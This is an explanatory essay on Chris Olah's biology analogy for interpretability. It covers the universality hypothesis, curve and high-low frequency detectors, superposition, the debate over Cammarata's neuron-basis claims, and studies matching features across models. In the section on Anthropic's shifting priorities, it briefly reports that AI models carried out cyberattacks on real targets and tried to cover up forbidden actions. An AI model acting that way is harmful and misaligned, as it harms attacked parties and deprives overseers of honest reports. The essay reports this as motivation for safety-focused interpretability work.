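# Chris Olah's biology analogy and the universality hypothesis for neural networks

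## What did Chris Olah claim about neural networks in 2020?

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "beagle", by passing numbers through layers of simple units. Its designers choose the layout and the training procedure, but training sets the millions or billions of numbers that determine what the network does. Engineers can therefore build a network that works without knowing how it works. Interpretability research tries to find out, and its "mechanistic" branch tries to recover the algorithms that a trained network runs.

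According to *Who is Chris Olah?* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Chris Olah co-founded the AI company Anthropic and leads its interpretability research. He worked at Google Brain from 2015 and led OpenAI's interpretability team from 2018 to 2020.

Olah's best-known statement about what neural networks are like inside is *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay published in March of that year, when he was still at OpenAI. *Zoom In* proposed that a network consists of parts a person can understand, that these parts join into small working mechanisms, and that much the same parts and mechanisms form in different networks. The third claim is the universality hypothesis. The essay has six authors, and Olah wrote most of the text.

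### A curve detector, part by part

Most of the essay's examples come from InceptionV1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. One of the classifier's early layers, mixed3b, contains ten neurons that respond to curves.

A neuron is one unit of the network. It takes the outputs of neurons in the layer before, multiplies each by a weight (a number that training has fixed), and adds up the results. If the sum is positive the neuron passes it on, and otherwise it outputs zero:

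output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Here the x's are the earlier outputs, the w's are the weights, and b is a constant that training also sets. An active earlier neuron excites the later one if the weight between them is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. InceptionV1 repeats this calculation at many positions in the image, so each neuron works like a small window sliding over it.

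A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. Each of the ten curve neurons represents a curve at a particular angle, with a radius of around 60 pixels. If a researcher slowly rotates a picture of a curve, one neuron stops firing as the next starts, and together the ten cover the full circle of angles, with a couple of gaps. InceptionV1 was trained only to name the object in a photograph, not to detect curves, and the curve detectors formed during that training.

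*Curve Detectors*, a follow-up article, reports a long series of checks on whether the neurons detect curves or something that tends to occur with curves. When the researchers started from random noise and adjusted an image to excite one of these neurons as much as possible, they always got curves. Nick Cammarata also sorted more than 800 photographs by hand, without seeing how the neuron had responded, and the photographs he labelled as curves were largely the ones that excited it most. Simple drawn curves raised its response to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average. "Curve detector" describes the neuron's strong responses well, but its weaker ones only loosely. When the team weighted each response by its size, clear and imperfect curves accounted for only 55% of the neuron's total output, and the team attributed the rest to labelling errors and noise. Barely visible changes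 in a drawn curve could also change the response by several standard deviations.

A circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them. The layers before mixed3b already contain smaller, cruder curve detectors, and the curve neurons take most of their input from these and from line detectors. Between one early curve detector and one later one of the same orientation lies a five-by-five grid of weights, one for each relative position. Printed as a picture, the grid shows a curve: the large positive weights lie along an arc, with small negative or zero weights around it. The later neuron therefore fires when, at each point along the arc, the earlier neuron has found a short piece of curve running in the right direction. Early detectors of the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same arc, and as the preferred angle turns from one curve neuron to the next,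 the pattern of weights turns with it. (The grid is a slight simplification. InceptionV1 does this step in two stages, and multiplying them together ignores one of the cut-offs at zero.)

This account is detailed enough that Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, could set the weights of a small network by hand to follow the algorithm they had found in InceptionV1. Their artificial curve neurons responded approximately as the learned ones do across a range of radii and angles.

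### When one neuron is not one feature

Each curve feature has a neuron more or less to itself, but a later neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images optimised to activate it contain whiskers, fur and shiny bumpers, but no feature common to them all. Neurons that respond to several seemingly unrelated things are called polysemantic, and they make weights very hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 connections that nobody can consider separately.

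Partly for this reason, Olah and his co-authors said that features correspond to directions, which can be single neurons but don't have to be. A direction is a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. If two neurons output a and b, then 0.8a + 0.6b is a direction, and so is a on its own.

They proposed that polysemantic neurons result from superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading them over shared neurons. This is possible because a space with n dimensions has only n mutually perpendicular directions but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones, which may be enough if the features seldom occur together. In the essay's example, the signal from a clean car detector seemed to spread in the next layer over neurons that mostly respond to dogs. Cammarata has since called this a misreading in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*.

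Superposition is still a hypothesis. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons for all its features. How serious a problem polysemantic neurons are depends partly on what researchers measure. Earlier work mostly looked at what makes neurons fire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons in language models add to the output. They found a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

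The standard tool for finding features that have no neuron of their own is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to reconstruct a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. Its training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total strength of the features used, and the second penalty keeps most features at zero for any given input. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that researchers used this tool on the original example and found additional curve detectors that were absent from the well-studied family of neurons, so counting neurons undercounts the features even for curves.

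### Three claims, after Schwann

With these terms in hand, the claims of *Zoom In* are short.

1. Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks. They correspond to directions, and researchers can study and understand them rigorously.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can also study and understand rigorously.
3. "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks."

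The format comes from the history of biology. In 1839 the German physiologist Theodor Schwann made three claims about cells, among the earliest statements of something like modern cell theory. He held that the cell is the unit of structure and organisation in living things, and that it is both a distinct entity and a building block of the organism. Biologists still accept both ideas. His third claim, that cells form freely, much as crystals do, was wrong.

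Olah and colleagues modeled their claims on Schwann's because he had been partly wrong. They thought it was worth stating a strong version of their beliefs even at the risk of making a similar mistake, and they called their own claims speculative. They meant the claims both as empirical descriptions of networks and as advice about how it is useful to think of them. The comparison with cells is part of the essay's wider argument that interpretability should become a natural science with something like a microscope.

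The first claim was contested in 2020. Some researchers took the existence of meaningful neurons almost for granted. Others had evidence that image models rely mainly on texture and local patterns, and suspected that researchers had misread the neurons that seemed to represent ears or cars. The authors responded with detailed case studies and with their experience of looking at neurons for thousands of hours, which had persuaded them that the typical neuron (or failing that, some other direction) is understandable. Anyone can check the case studies, but the judgement about the typical neuron rested on the authors' experience.

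### The evidence for universality in 2020

Olah and his coauthors had much less evidence for the third claim. They showed curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in four image networks with quite different designs: AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. Nobody had expected to find high-low frequency detectors.

A high-low frequency detector responds where fine detail lies on one side of its window and a smooth or blurry area on the other. This can help show where an object ends, since photographs often have a sharp subject against an unfocused background. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) reports fifteen such neurons in InceptionV1, each with a preferred orientation. Each detector takes input from two groups of earlier neurons, one that responds to fine texture in general and one that responds to smooth texture. On one side of the window, its weights are positive from the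 fine-texture group and negative from the smooth-texture group. On the other side, the signs are reversed.

High-low frequency detectors are an odd feature that nobody was looking for, which makes them better evidence than curve detectors. Anyone designing a vision system might think of detecting curves, and animal brains appear to do it too, so a researcher who expects curve detectors may be quick to see them.

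Olah and his co-authors had also seen a couple of low-level features form repeatedly in plain networks that they trained from scratch, and in models trained on Places365, a dataset of scenes, instead of ImageNet. They called all of this evidence anecdotal. It came from the early layers of image classifiers, most of which were trained on the same photographs. Researchers already agreed that the first layer of such models learns Gabor filters, which respond to edges at a given angle. Finding the same curve detectors a few layers later extends that result modestly, but it doesn't show whether dog-head detectors recur, or whether any features recur in language models.

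The idea was older. In 2015 Li, Yosinski and colleagues had asked whether different networks learn the same representations, which they called "convergent learning", and several groups had since found highly correlated neurons or similar layers in separately trained networks. Olah and his co-authors found this work suggestive but not decisive, because two neurons can be correlated without detecting the same feature. For example, a detector for fur texture and a detector for whole dog bodies will fire on many of the same photographs.

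Olah and his colleagues set a standard of proof with two stages. Researchers would first have to characterise several features carefully and show that the same features, not just correlated ones, form in many models. They would then have to find matching features across several layers of each model and show that the same pattern of weights connects them. The 2021 article made a small start on the second stage by breaking down the weights behind the high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet and in versions of InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50. In each network, it found the same two components in the same nearly symmetrical arrangement. In the networks where it compared depth, the detectors appeared between 29% and 33% of the way through.

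*Zoom In* also argued that discovering a feature in artificial networks before finding it in a brain would be extremely strong evidence for universality. Some neuroscientists had suggested to Olah and his co-authors that high-low frequency detectors might be such a feature.

### What depends on the answer

Circuits research could continue even if universality, the third claim, were false. There would be nothing to study if features could not be understood or circuits could not be read, whereas the failure of universality would change what the research was useful for. The essay illustrates this with a thought experiment. If every species had cells with a completely different set of organelles and proteins, would anyone still study "the cell", or would biologists study only a few especially important species? If every animal had an unrelated anatomy, would anyone seriously study more than humans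 and a couple of domestic animals?

The essay's most favourable case for neural networks is a "periodic table of visual features" that researchers compile once and then recognise in model after model. In the least favourable case, they would have to take apart each important model separately and hope that such models "stop changing every year". The essay also allows for intermediate cases, where some lessons carry over and others do not.

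Much of the later argument is about that middle ground, and it distinguishes weak from strong universality, which *Zoom In* did not do. Barez and colleagues use weak universality to mean that networks learn the same algorithms or recurring patterns of computation, even where they encode them differently. They use strong universality to mean that the internal representations themselves converge on one shared form.

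Other papers distinguish strong from weak universality differently. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) defines the strong version as the claim that the same core features and circuits arise in all networks with similar tasks, data and training techniques. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) studied small networks that learned a family of mathematical operations. It found evidence for weak but not strong universality, because every network used a variant of one algorithm but different networks could learn different sets of representations. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) has four separate levels instead of two: shared input-output behaviour, shared computational steps, shared information in representations, and shared roles for individual components.

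These differences affect what counts as a positive result. Suppose two networks both build curve detectors from smaller curve detectors, but one gives each curve its own neuron and the other spreads its curves over shared neurons. Comparing their features and circuits will reveal the same mechanism in both, even though the networks may appear to have little in common neuron by neuron.

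## Why does Olah compare interpretability to biology, and how well does the comparison hold?

Before researchers can compare the parts of two networks, someone has to describe a single network carefully, and other researchers have to accept the description as science. In 2020, Olah and colleagues described a worry among interpretability researchers that others found their work too qualitative and did not take it very seriously. Olah and colleagues addressed this worry by comparing interpretability to biology.

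### The microscope and the small circuit

Olah and his co-authors write that the microscope was little used as a scientific tool for around fifty years. Then Robert Hooke published *Micrographia*, a collection of drawings of things he had seen through one, including the first picture of a cell. The discovery of cells was qualitative, but it led to a new science with its own objects of study. They wondered whether research on neural networks had reached a similar, more modest turning point. Most interpretability work at the time looked for a simple explanation of everything a network did. Olah and his co-authors proposed instead to spend thousands of hours tracing individual neurons and weights.

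They also drew on the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who described how researchers struggle when their field has no paradigm, meaning no shared view of what to study and how. Interpretability seemed to them to lack one. Researchers did not even agree on how to judge a result. Some wanted a benchmark for interpretability methods, and others wanted to test explanations on users. Olah and his co-authors suggested the standard of natural science, under which researchers make empirical claims about a network that can turn out false, as biologists do about an organism.

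"Zoom In" starts with small circuits because claims about a whole network are hard to get right. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights. Claims about circuits can therefore be tested rigorously, but they are narrow, and a true statement about a dozen neurons is little help in predicting what the whole model will do. Olah and his co-authors hoped that researchers could eventually break down statements about a model's behaviour into statements about its circuits.

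One of the essay's examples is a circuit for dog heads. InceptionV1 has to distinguish about a hundred kinds of dog. Over three layers, it has two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. The pathways inhibit each other at each step, which sharpens the contrast. Further neurons take input from both pathways and respond to a head facing either way. A much cruder method could have worked, such as neurons that fire at any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. The description leaves out some more direct connections, and when the essay appeared the team had not yet tested it by editing the weights.

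### Anatomy, motifs, genes and echolocation

Olah extended the comparison in a rough note from October 2021, *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning*. Researchers had already linked deep learning to physics, mainly through scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance improves as its size, data and computing power grow. Olah thought that analogies with physics encourage people to zoom out, while those with biology encourage them to return to the details. He warned that his biological analogies were speculative and weaker than the connections with physics, and that he was a layperson in evolutionary biology.

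Olah's broadest analogy is with anatomy. He compared trained networks to alien organisms, and interpretability researchers to the first anatomists to perform dissections. He likened the distinctive weight patterns in some layers to tissues, groups of neurons that specialise in one task to brain regions, and individual features and circuits to tiny veins. He cautioned that early anatomists described what they found before they had principles to organise it, and that interpretability was at the same stage.

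The analogy with circuit motifs is more specific. Genes switch one another on and off in networks, and biologists who study these networks look for motifs, small wiring patterns that recur. One is the toggle switch, in which two elements suppress each other so that only one stays active. Olah saw a version of it in the dog-head circuit, spread over successive layers. When the same weights recur in rotated form, as in the curve detectors, recognising the motif can also simplify a circuit by as much as fifty times. But many of the biologists' methods do not carry over directly, because they assume that most elements are unconnected, while most neurons in neighbouring layers of a neural network are connected.

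Olah also compared polysemantic neurons to pleiotropy, in which one gene has several unrelated effects. He suggested only that researchers in each field might learn something from the other.

Olah compares universality to convergent evolution. Separately trained networks form the same features, much as dolphins and bats evolved echolocation independently. He cautions that the famous biological cases are abilities, such as flight, and that it is unsurprising when two networks trained on the same task acquire the same ability. Universal features are internal, so a closer parallel is two organisms that independently come to use the same chemical. Universal circuits are more specific still, and Olah compared them to the same mutation arising more than once. Examples of convergent evolution in animals therefore lend little support to the claim that networks share circuits.

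*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced the internal mechanisms that Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models, uses in a variety of contexts. Olah, a co-author, explained the title by comparing evolution with gradient descent, the training procedure that repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the network's error. Both are simple processes with intricate products, and interpretability studies what gradient descent produced, much as biology studies what evolution produced. He also argued that a qualitative study of one model deserves publication, just as a careful description of one species does.

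In May 2026 Olah spoke at the Vatican launch of Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI. The encyclical describes current systems as "more 'cultivated' than 'built'", because developers create a framework in which the intelligence "grows". *Reify This* (Weatherby, Shoemaker and Recht, The Ideas Letter, 2026) traces that metaphor to Olah, who had earlier written that the elegance of machine learning "is the elegance of biology, not the elegance of math or physics". At the launch he called what had grown "far more subtle, odd, and beautiful" than science fiction had led people to expect. He also reported internal states that "functionally mirror" joy, fear and grief, but said he did not know what this meant.

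### Objections from neuroscience, evolution and physics

If networks are like organisms, the methods of biology should work on them, but there is some reason to doubt that those methods work even on simpler machines. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience techniques to the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers that engineers understand completely. In one experiment, they disabled the transistors one at a time in a simulation of the chip running three video games. Some transistors were essential to only one game. These transistors perform simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that have nothing to do with any particular game, but a neuroscientist might have concluded from the experiment that they were "Donkey Kong transistors". The techniques found structure in the data but didn't reveal how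 the chip processes information.

Olah replies to such worries that interpretability has many advantages over neuroscience, including access to all the weights. This only partly answers them, because Jonas and Kording had the chip's complete wiring diagram and could record every transistor. How researchers use the weights matters more. For the curve detectors, they read an algorithm off the weights and then rebuilt the detectors by hand, which nobody could do from a list of essential transistors. A researcher who only switches a feature off and watches the output change could still wrongly conclude that the feature is specific to that output, as one might for a transistor that Donkey Kong needs to run.

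Naomi Saphra accepts the comparison with biology and uses it to criticise how people practise interpretability. In *Interpretability Creationism* (2023), Saphra argues that researchers should explain a network's structure through its training, as biologists explain an organism's structure through its evolution. A part that looks purposeful in the finished model may be a side effect or a leftover from an earlier stage of training.

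Olah suggested that studying a network over the course of training would be like developmental anatomy. He guessed that neurons sometimes compete to detect the same thing until one takes over and the others switch to detecting something else. Cammarata described a neuron that began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and ended up also detecting "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Without knowing this history, someone could easily think the neuron had unrelated jobs.

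An evolutionary account also needs to identify what evolves. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026), in *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, tried to treat circuits as units that survive or die out under gradient descent, and found that the predictions depended on exactly how a circuit and its environment were defined. Biologists can usually tell where one animal ends and the next begins, but researchers partly decide where a circuit ends. The essay concludes that this question of boundaries, which had looked like a detail, is the real source of confusion.

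Other researchers would prefer a theory in the style of physics, with quantitative laws that hold for networks in general and do not depend on a catalogue of parts. Their model is scaling laws, which are far more general than a description of one image classifier. But such laws describe overall performance. *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* points out that overall performance improves smoothly as language models grow, while particular abilities can appear suddenly. Performance on basic arithmetic, for example, seemed to jump at around ten billion weights. Olah was tempted to think that one internal strategy had displaced another at that point. Looking inside the models might confirm or refute this guess, but a curve of average performance could not.

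### Are the features really there?

Weatherby, Shoemaker and Recht doubt that interpretability researchers are discovering anything comparable to cells. They accuse the researchers of reification, which means treating an abstraction as if it were a thing. The main precedent they cite is intelligence testing. Early psychometricians gave people many tests, used a statistical method called factor analysis to reduce the correlations between scores to a single number, *g*, and then treated *g* as the cause of the scores they had computed it from. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould objected that factor analysis will extract a factor from any set of variables, however unrelated.

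Weatherby and his co-authors regard the sparse autoencoder as a modern form of factor analysis, and point out that someone still has to decide what each feature means. Their central example is an experiment in which Anthropic researchers found a feature in Claude that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in images and in text in several languages. When the researchers held the feature at a fixed value and asked Claude what it was, Claude said it was the bridge. The critics consider this example cherry-picked from some ten million features. They maintain that for every clean example there are hundreds or thousands of senseless ones, and Anthropic had Claude write the labels. In later experiments by other researchers, the sentence "Homer takes us on an epic journey" was labeled "numeric values and related words".

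The rest of their argument goes beyond interpretability. They believe language models automate reification for everyone, because a model will supply a plausible connection for whatever a user types. One of their examples is a man in Toronto who came to believe, over three weeks of talking with ChatGPT, that he had founded a new branch of mathematics. They also reject the word "grown" because companies design these systems.

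That last point is weaker than it looks, because companies design the layout and the training procedure but not the weights, which are what Olah's metaphor concerns. The comparison with *g* is more serious, but nobody could hold a person's *g* at a fixed value and watch what happened, whereas the Anthropic team did intervene on the bridge feature, and the model's answers changed as expected from the label. This is good evidence for that one label, but not for the millions that no one has tested. The critics are right to be suspicious of automatic labels that no experiment supports. Their criticism applies much less to the curve detectors, because people labelled the images by hand and then checked the account against the weights.

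### The car circuit, six years later

In October 2026 Cammarata, a co-author of *Zoom In*, announced that the team had misread the car circuit, the essay's only example of superposition. When he and Olah found the circuit in 2019, they assumed that the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. He has since concluded that no later neuron reads it from there. To his knowledge, no one has published a second circuit with the same structure.

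Cammarata has also changed his mind about the neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2020 he and his co-authors explicitly denied that the neuron was responding to something the two had in common. He now thinks it detects a V shape that both contain, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

Cammarata claims more broadly that most neurons are legible. He blames design flaws for the hard-to-interpret neurons in InceptionV1's late layers, and says weak tools made them seem even harder to interpret. After he retrained the network with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. He then turned to Qwen3-32B, an open language model. Its neurons can output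 negative as well as positive numbers, and he counts the two directions, or "poles", separately. In preliminary audits, he estimated that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

Cammarata describes the essay as an informal working hypothesis and warns against relying on its percentages. They depend on how many weak responses one counts and what one considers a single job. He included them partly because early readers felt lost without them.

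A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), has firmer measurements from a newer Qwen model. Its five authors, who include Cammarata, are all from Goodfire. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the studied neuron activations each time the model ran raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron, and a second model used the descriptions to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage. This test was fairly easy because the comparison passages were random text, and most random passages have nothing to do with any given neuron. In a harder test, the second model simulated a neuron's strong responses word by word, which undid 73% of the recoverable damage from deleting the neuron. The researchers concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

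Support has also come from outside Goodfire. Shone and Dunlap, who worked with Anthropic, describe a neuron that is active both for a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for one about who wrote a Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic when described by its inputs, but it has the same effect on the output in both cases, pushing the model towards the word "John".

Other researchers were less impressed. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* relays reactions from a report in MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and complained that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Hilton's complaint is compatible with Cammarata's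 figures, because a person could find nearly every neuron interpretable and still have no idea how millions of them combine to produce an answer.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply on the forum LessWrong, measured that problem in 23 open models. It took the companion paper's 2.9% as the permitted rise in error and measured how many neurons each model needs, word by word, to stay within it. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rises about twentyfold because the largest model has so many more neurons. Even if each neuron is as readable as before, there are far more of them to read.

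Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream instead, the shared list of numbers that each layer of a language model reads and adds to. On this view, models near full capacity compress extra features into the stream, where the need for space is greatest, and keep them out of the neurons, where interference would cause too much noise. If this is right, Cammarata could be correct about the neurons, but researchers would still need a way to separate the features in the residual stream.

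The episode both supports and undermines the method of *Zoom In*. The paper promised claims specific enough to be wrong, and this one was specific enough for Cammarata to go back, look for a neuron that used the car signal, and report that there was none. Yet the claim stood for six years and helped persuade much of the field to stop studying neurons directly, and Cammarata was one of the two people who had made it. Natural science relies on other people repeating important observations, so a single circuit in a single network should not have had so much influence.

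### Dissection or diagnosis

By the time this argument began, two leading companies were already moving away from trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it no longer focused on ambitious reverse-engineering. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) wrote that the team would work directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI go well, and would measure its progress on test tasks that stand in for those problems. They urged other researchers to do the same. One commenter objected that curiosity drives the most important discoveries, and that neither Newton nor Darwin could have said in advance what their work would be good for.

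Anthropic's team, which Olah leads, announced a similar change a year later. Its main project had been to decompose models into interpretable components and describe how these interact. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that priorities had shifted substantially over the past year towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Models increasingly solve tasks without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the text may miss a problem. Claude and other systems had also carried out cyberattacks on real targets and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know what the models had been "thinking". The team continues some basic research, including studies of model cognition at other levels of abstraction.

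Neither decision refutes the comparison with biology. Lindsey's reasons are about urgency, and investigating why one model misbehaved on one occasion resembles medical diagnosis, which doctors practised long before anyone had a complete account of the cell. The decisions do weaken the hope from 2020 that researchers would explain a model's behaviour by building up from its circuits. Anthropic's team had pursued that programme for years, but put most of its effort elsewhere when it needed explanations quickly.

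## Do independently trained networks learn the same features?

By 2020, Olah and his co-authors had seen only a few features recur across networks, all in image classifiers. Researchers have since compared much larger networks, including language models.

### Matching neurons

The most direct test is to train the same network several times and look for neurons that fire on the same inputs. In 2024, *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* reported this test on five copies of GPT-2, an early language model. The copies had the same design and training data but different seeds, the random starting points of a training run. The researchers fed 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) through each copy and computed the correlation between the neurons of one copy and those of the others. A correlation of 1 means two neurons' outputs rise and fall perfectly together, and 0 means they have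 no tendency to do so.

Some neurons will correlate by chance, so the researchers repeated the comparison with random mixtures of neurons in place of the real ones. They called a neuron universal if its correlation with its best matches in the other copies exceeded this baseline by more than 0.5 on average. Only 4.16% of neurons met this threshold in the small version of GPT-2, and about 1.2% in the medium one. The researchers acknowledged that they had no principled way to choose the threshold. The universal neurons were usually easy to interpret. One fired almost exactly when the previous token contained a comma, and another fired in medical texts. Still, copies that differ only in their seed should be the easiest networks to match, so the low percentages were evidence against universality, at least for single neurons.

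Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, studied how the number of shared neurons changes as networks grow. They used language models from four families (GPT-2, Pythia, OPT and Qwen2.5), with roughly 100 million to 30 billion parameters, the values adjusted during training. They also used vision models with 80 million to 5 billion parameters, matching models that generate images with models that analyse them.

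For each comparison, the researchers took two models of similar size and gave both the same 10 million or so tokens, or the same 50,000 images. Different language models split text into tokens at different places, so the researchers averaged each neuron's activity over stretches of text whose boundaries both models shared. They then correlated every neuron in one model with every neuron in the other, and counted two neurons as shared only if each correlated most strongly with the other.

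The number of shared neurons, |R|, followed a power law:

|R| = c·x^α

Here x is the average number of neurons in the two models, and c is a constant that depends on the model families compared. The exponent α was between about 0.5 and 0.7 for both language and vision models. Because α is below 1, larger models share more neurons but a smaller fraction of their total. At α = 0.6, a tenfold increase in neurons multiplies the number shared by 10^0.6, or about four, so the shared fraction falls to about 40% of what it was.

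A bigger network offers more candidates for a match, which could in principle produce such a curve by itself. To check, the team ran the same procedure on untrained networks and found few matches and no trend. They also shuffled the inputs to trained models, comparing one model's response to a passage with the other's response to a different passage, and found only about 20 to 100 matches, again with no steady growth. The law therefore reflects something the networks learned. It fits the data very closely, but each curve rests on only three to six model sizes, and one vision model family, DINOv3, doesn't follow it. DINOv3's training procedure pushes its internal representations to resemble those from earlier in training, and Dravid and colleagues suspect that this changes how neurons come to represent features.

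### What the shared neurons do

Shared neurons also become more selective as models grow. In language models, their effect on the output becomes concentrated on a small set of related words, while other neurons show little such focus at any size. For vision models, the team showed GPT-5.4 the twenty images that activated each neuron most strongly and asked whether a single visual feature explained them all. As models grew, the proportion of neurons judged to have a single feature rose among shared neurons and fell among the rest. These judgments are imperfect. In a separate test, GPT-5.4 was 79% accurate at predicting which new images would activate a neuron, where guessing would give 50%.

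In larger language models, the shared neurons are also more likely to respond to specialised material such as code and mathematics. One shared neuron in a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters responds to JavaScript. When the researchers used this neuron alone to pick JavaScript functions out of a collection in several programming languages, it found almost exactly the right set, scoring 0.98 out of 1. Another neuron in the same model also fired on JavaScript but had no match in the other model. It scored 0.09, barely above the 0.06 for random selection.

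Dravid and colleagues explain the power law and the growing selectivity with a model of limited capacity. They rank features by how much each helps the network and assume that the benefit of the feature at rank r is r^−β, with β greater than 1. The network has a fixed capacity, proportional to its number of neurons N, for isolating features in their own neurons. Each further increase in a feature's isolation helps less than the last. The best allocation isolates features down to some cutoff rank r₀, giving the feature at rank r an amount (r₀/r)^β − 1, and leaves everything below the cutoff mixed. These amounts sum to about r₀^β, so r₀ grows in proportion to N^(1/β). An α of 0.6 would then correspond to a β of about 1.7. As N grows, the cutoff moves down the ranking to rarer features, and the features already above it become more isolated.

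The explanation fits the measurements, but the researchers assumed the ranking of features rather than measuring it. The explanation also depends on the superposition hypothesis that networks have more features than neurons, which Cammarata now doubts. The counts do not depend on that hypothesis.

Matching individual neurons between networks can miss a shared feature if one network spreads it over several neurons. Dravid and colleagues add that networks may share circuits, attention heads (the components that carry information between positions in a text) or groups of directions without having matching neurons. Their matching rule also discards duplicates, because each neuron can belong to only one pair. But it sets no minimum correlation, so some accepted pairs could be only loosely similar. Their counts are better evidence of how sharing changes with size than of how much two networks have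 in common.

### Matching features from sparse autoencoders

Several groups have compared models by the features that sparse autoencoders find, instead of by their neurons. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) paired each feature in one language model with the feature in another that fired most similarly. They dropped pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, pairs whose strongest tokens shared no keyword, and cases where several features matched the same one. They then asked whether the remaining features were arranged the same way relative to one another in both models, allowing for rotation.

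One pair of middle layers from the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2 had a similarity score of 0.70, against 0.009 when the researchers paired the features at random. Features for emotions in two small Pythia models scored 0.83, against 0.15 for random pairings. The arrangements are clearly related, but the filters typically kept only about 20% of the pairs and favoured those that already looked alike, so the high scores don't apply to most of the features the autoencoders found.

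In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) built the comparison into the training by using one autoencoder for three vision models, DINOv2, SigLIP and ViT, which had been trained on different tasks. At each step, the autoencoder converted one model's activity into a list of 6,144 possible features, then used that list to reconstruct the activity of all three models, so a feature that helped to reconstruct only one model was less useful.

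More than 1,000 features fired about equally often in all three models. They ranged from colours and curves to dog faces and the open jaws of animals. Features can fire equally often on different images, so the team also counted how often all three models activated a feature at the same place in the same image. For roughly the first hundred features, ranked by importance, this happened 50 to 80% of the time. The average over a longer list was only about 27 to 34%, depending on the model. The features that fired together most often also tended to contribute most to the reconstruction.

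Some features appeared mainly in one model. DINOv2, for example, had its own features for converging perspective lines, tilted views and the top faces of boxes. It is trained to match different crops of the same image, which may explain why it learned more about geometry.

When the researchers trained a separate autoencoder on each model, only 23 to 38% of the universal features had a reasonably close counterpart in those autoencoders. Joint training may reveal shared features that separate training misses, or it may create them, since its objective favours features that serve all three models. Counterparts were more common among the features that most often fired together, so at least those features do not seem to be artefacts of joint training.

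### Different models or different autoencoders?

Two lists of features may differ because of the autoencoders rather than the networks. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, showed how large this problem is by repeatedly training autoencoders on the same language model, with the same data in the same order, and changing only the autoencoder's seed.

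Two features counted as shared if they were each other's counterparts in the best overall matching and their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Both conditions had to hold for the weights that detect a feature and for the weights that write it back into the reconstruction. Two autoencoders trained on Pythia 160M shared 42% of their features. Two trained on the much larger Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features each, shared 30%. Even with nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical run appeared in none of the others.

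Many of the unshared features were interpretable, so each run missed features that a person would recognise as meaningful. Autoencoders that penalise the total strength of the features agreed more across runs than a newer type that keeps a fixed number of the strongest. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an autoencoder gives a useful way of dividing up a network's activity rather than a complete list of the features the network uses.

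This is a serious problem for anyone hoping to compile a periodic table of features with this tool. But each comparison used only one language model, so the result is not direct evidence about whether two models differ. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, had already tried to separate the two sources of disagreement. For each feature in a small Pythia model, they looked for the best match by correlation under three conditions.

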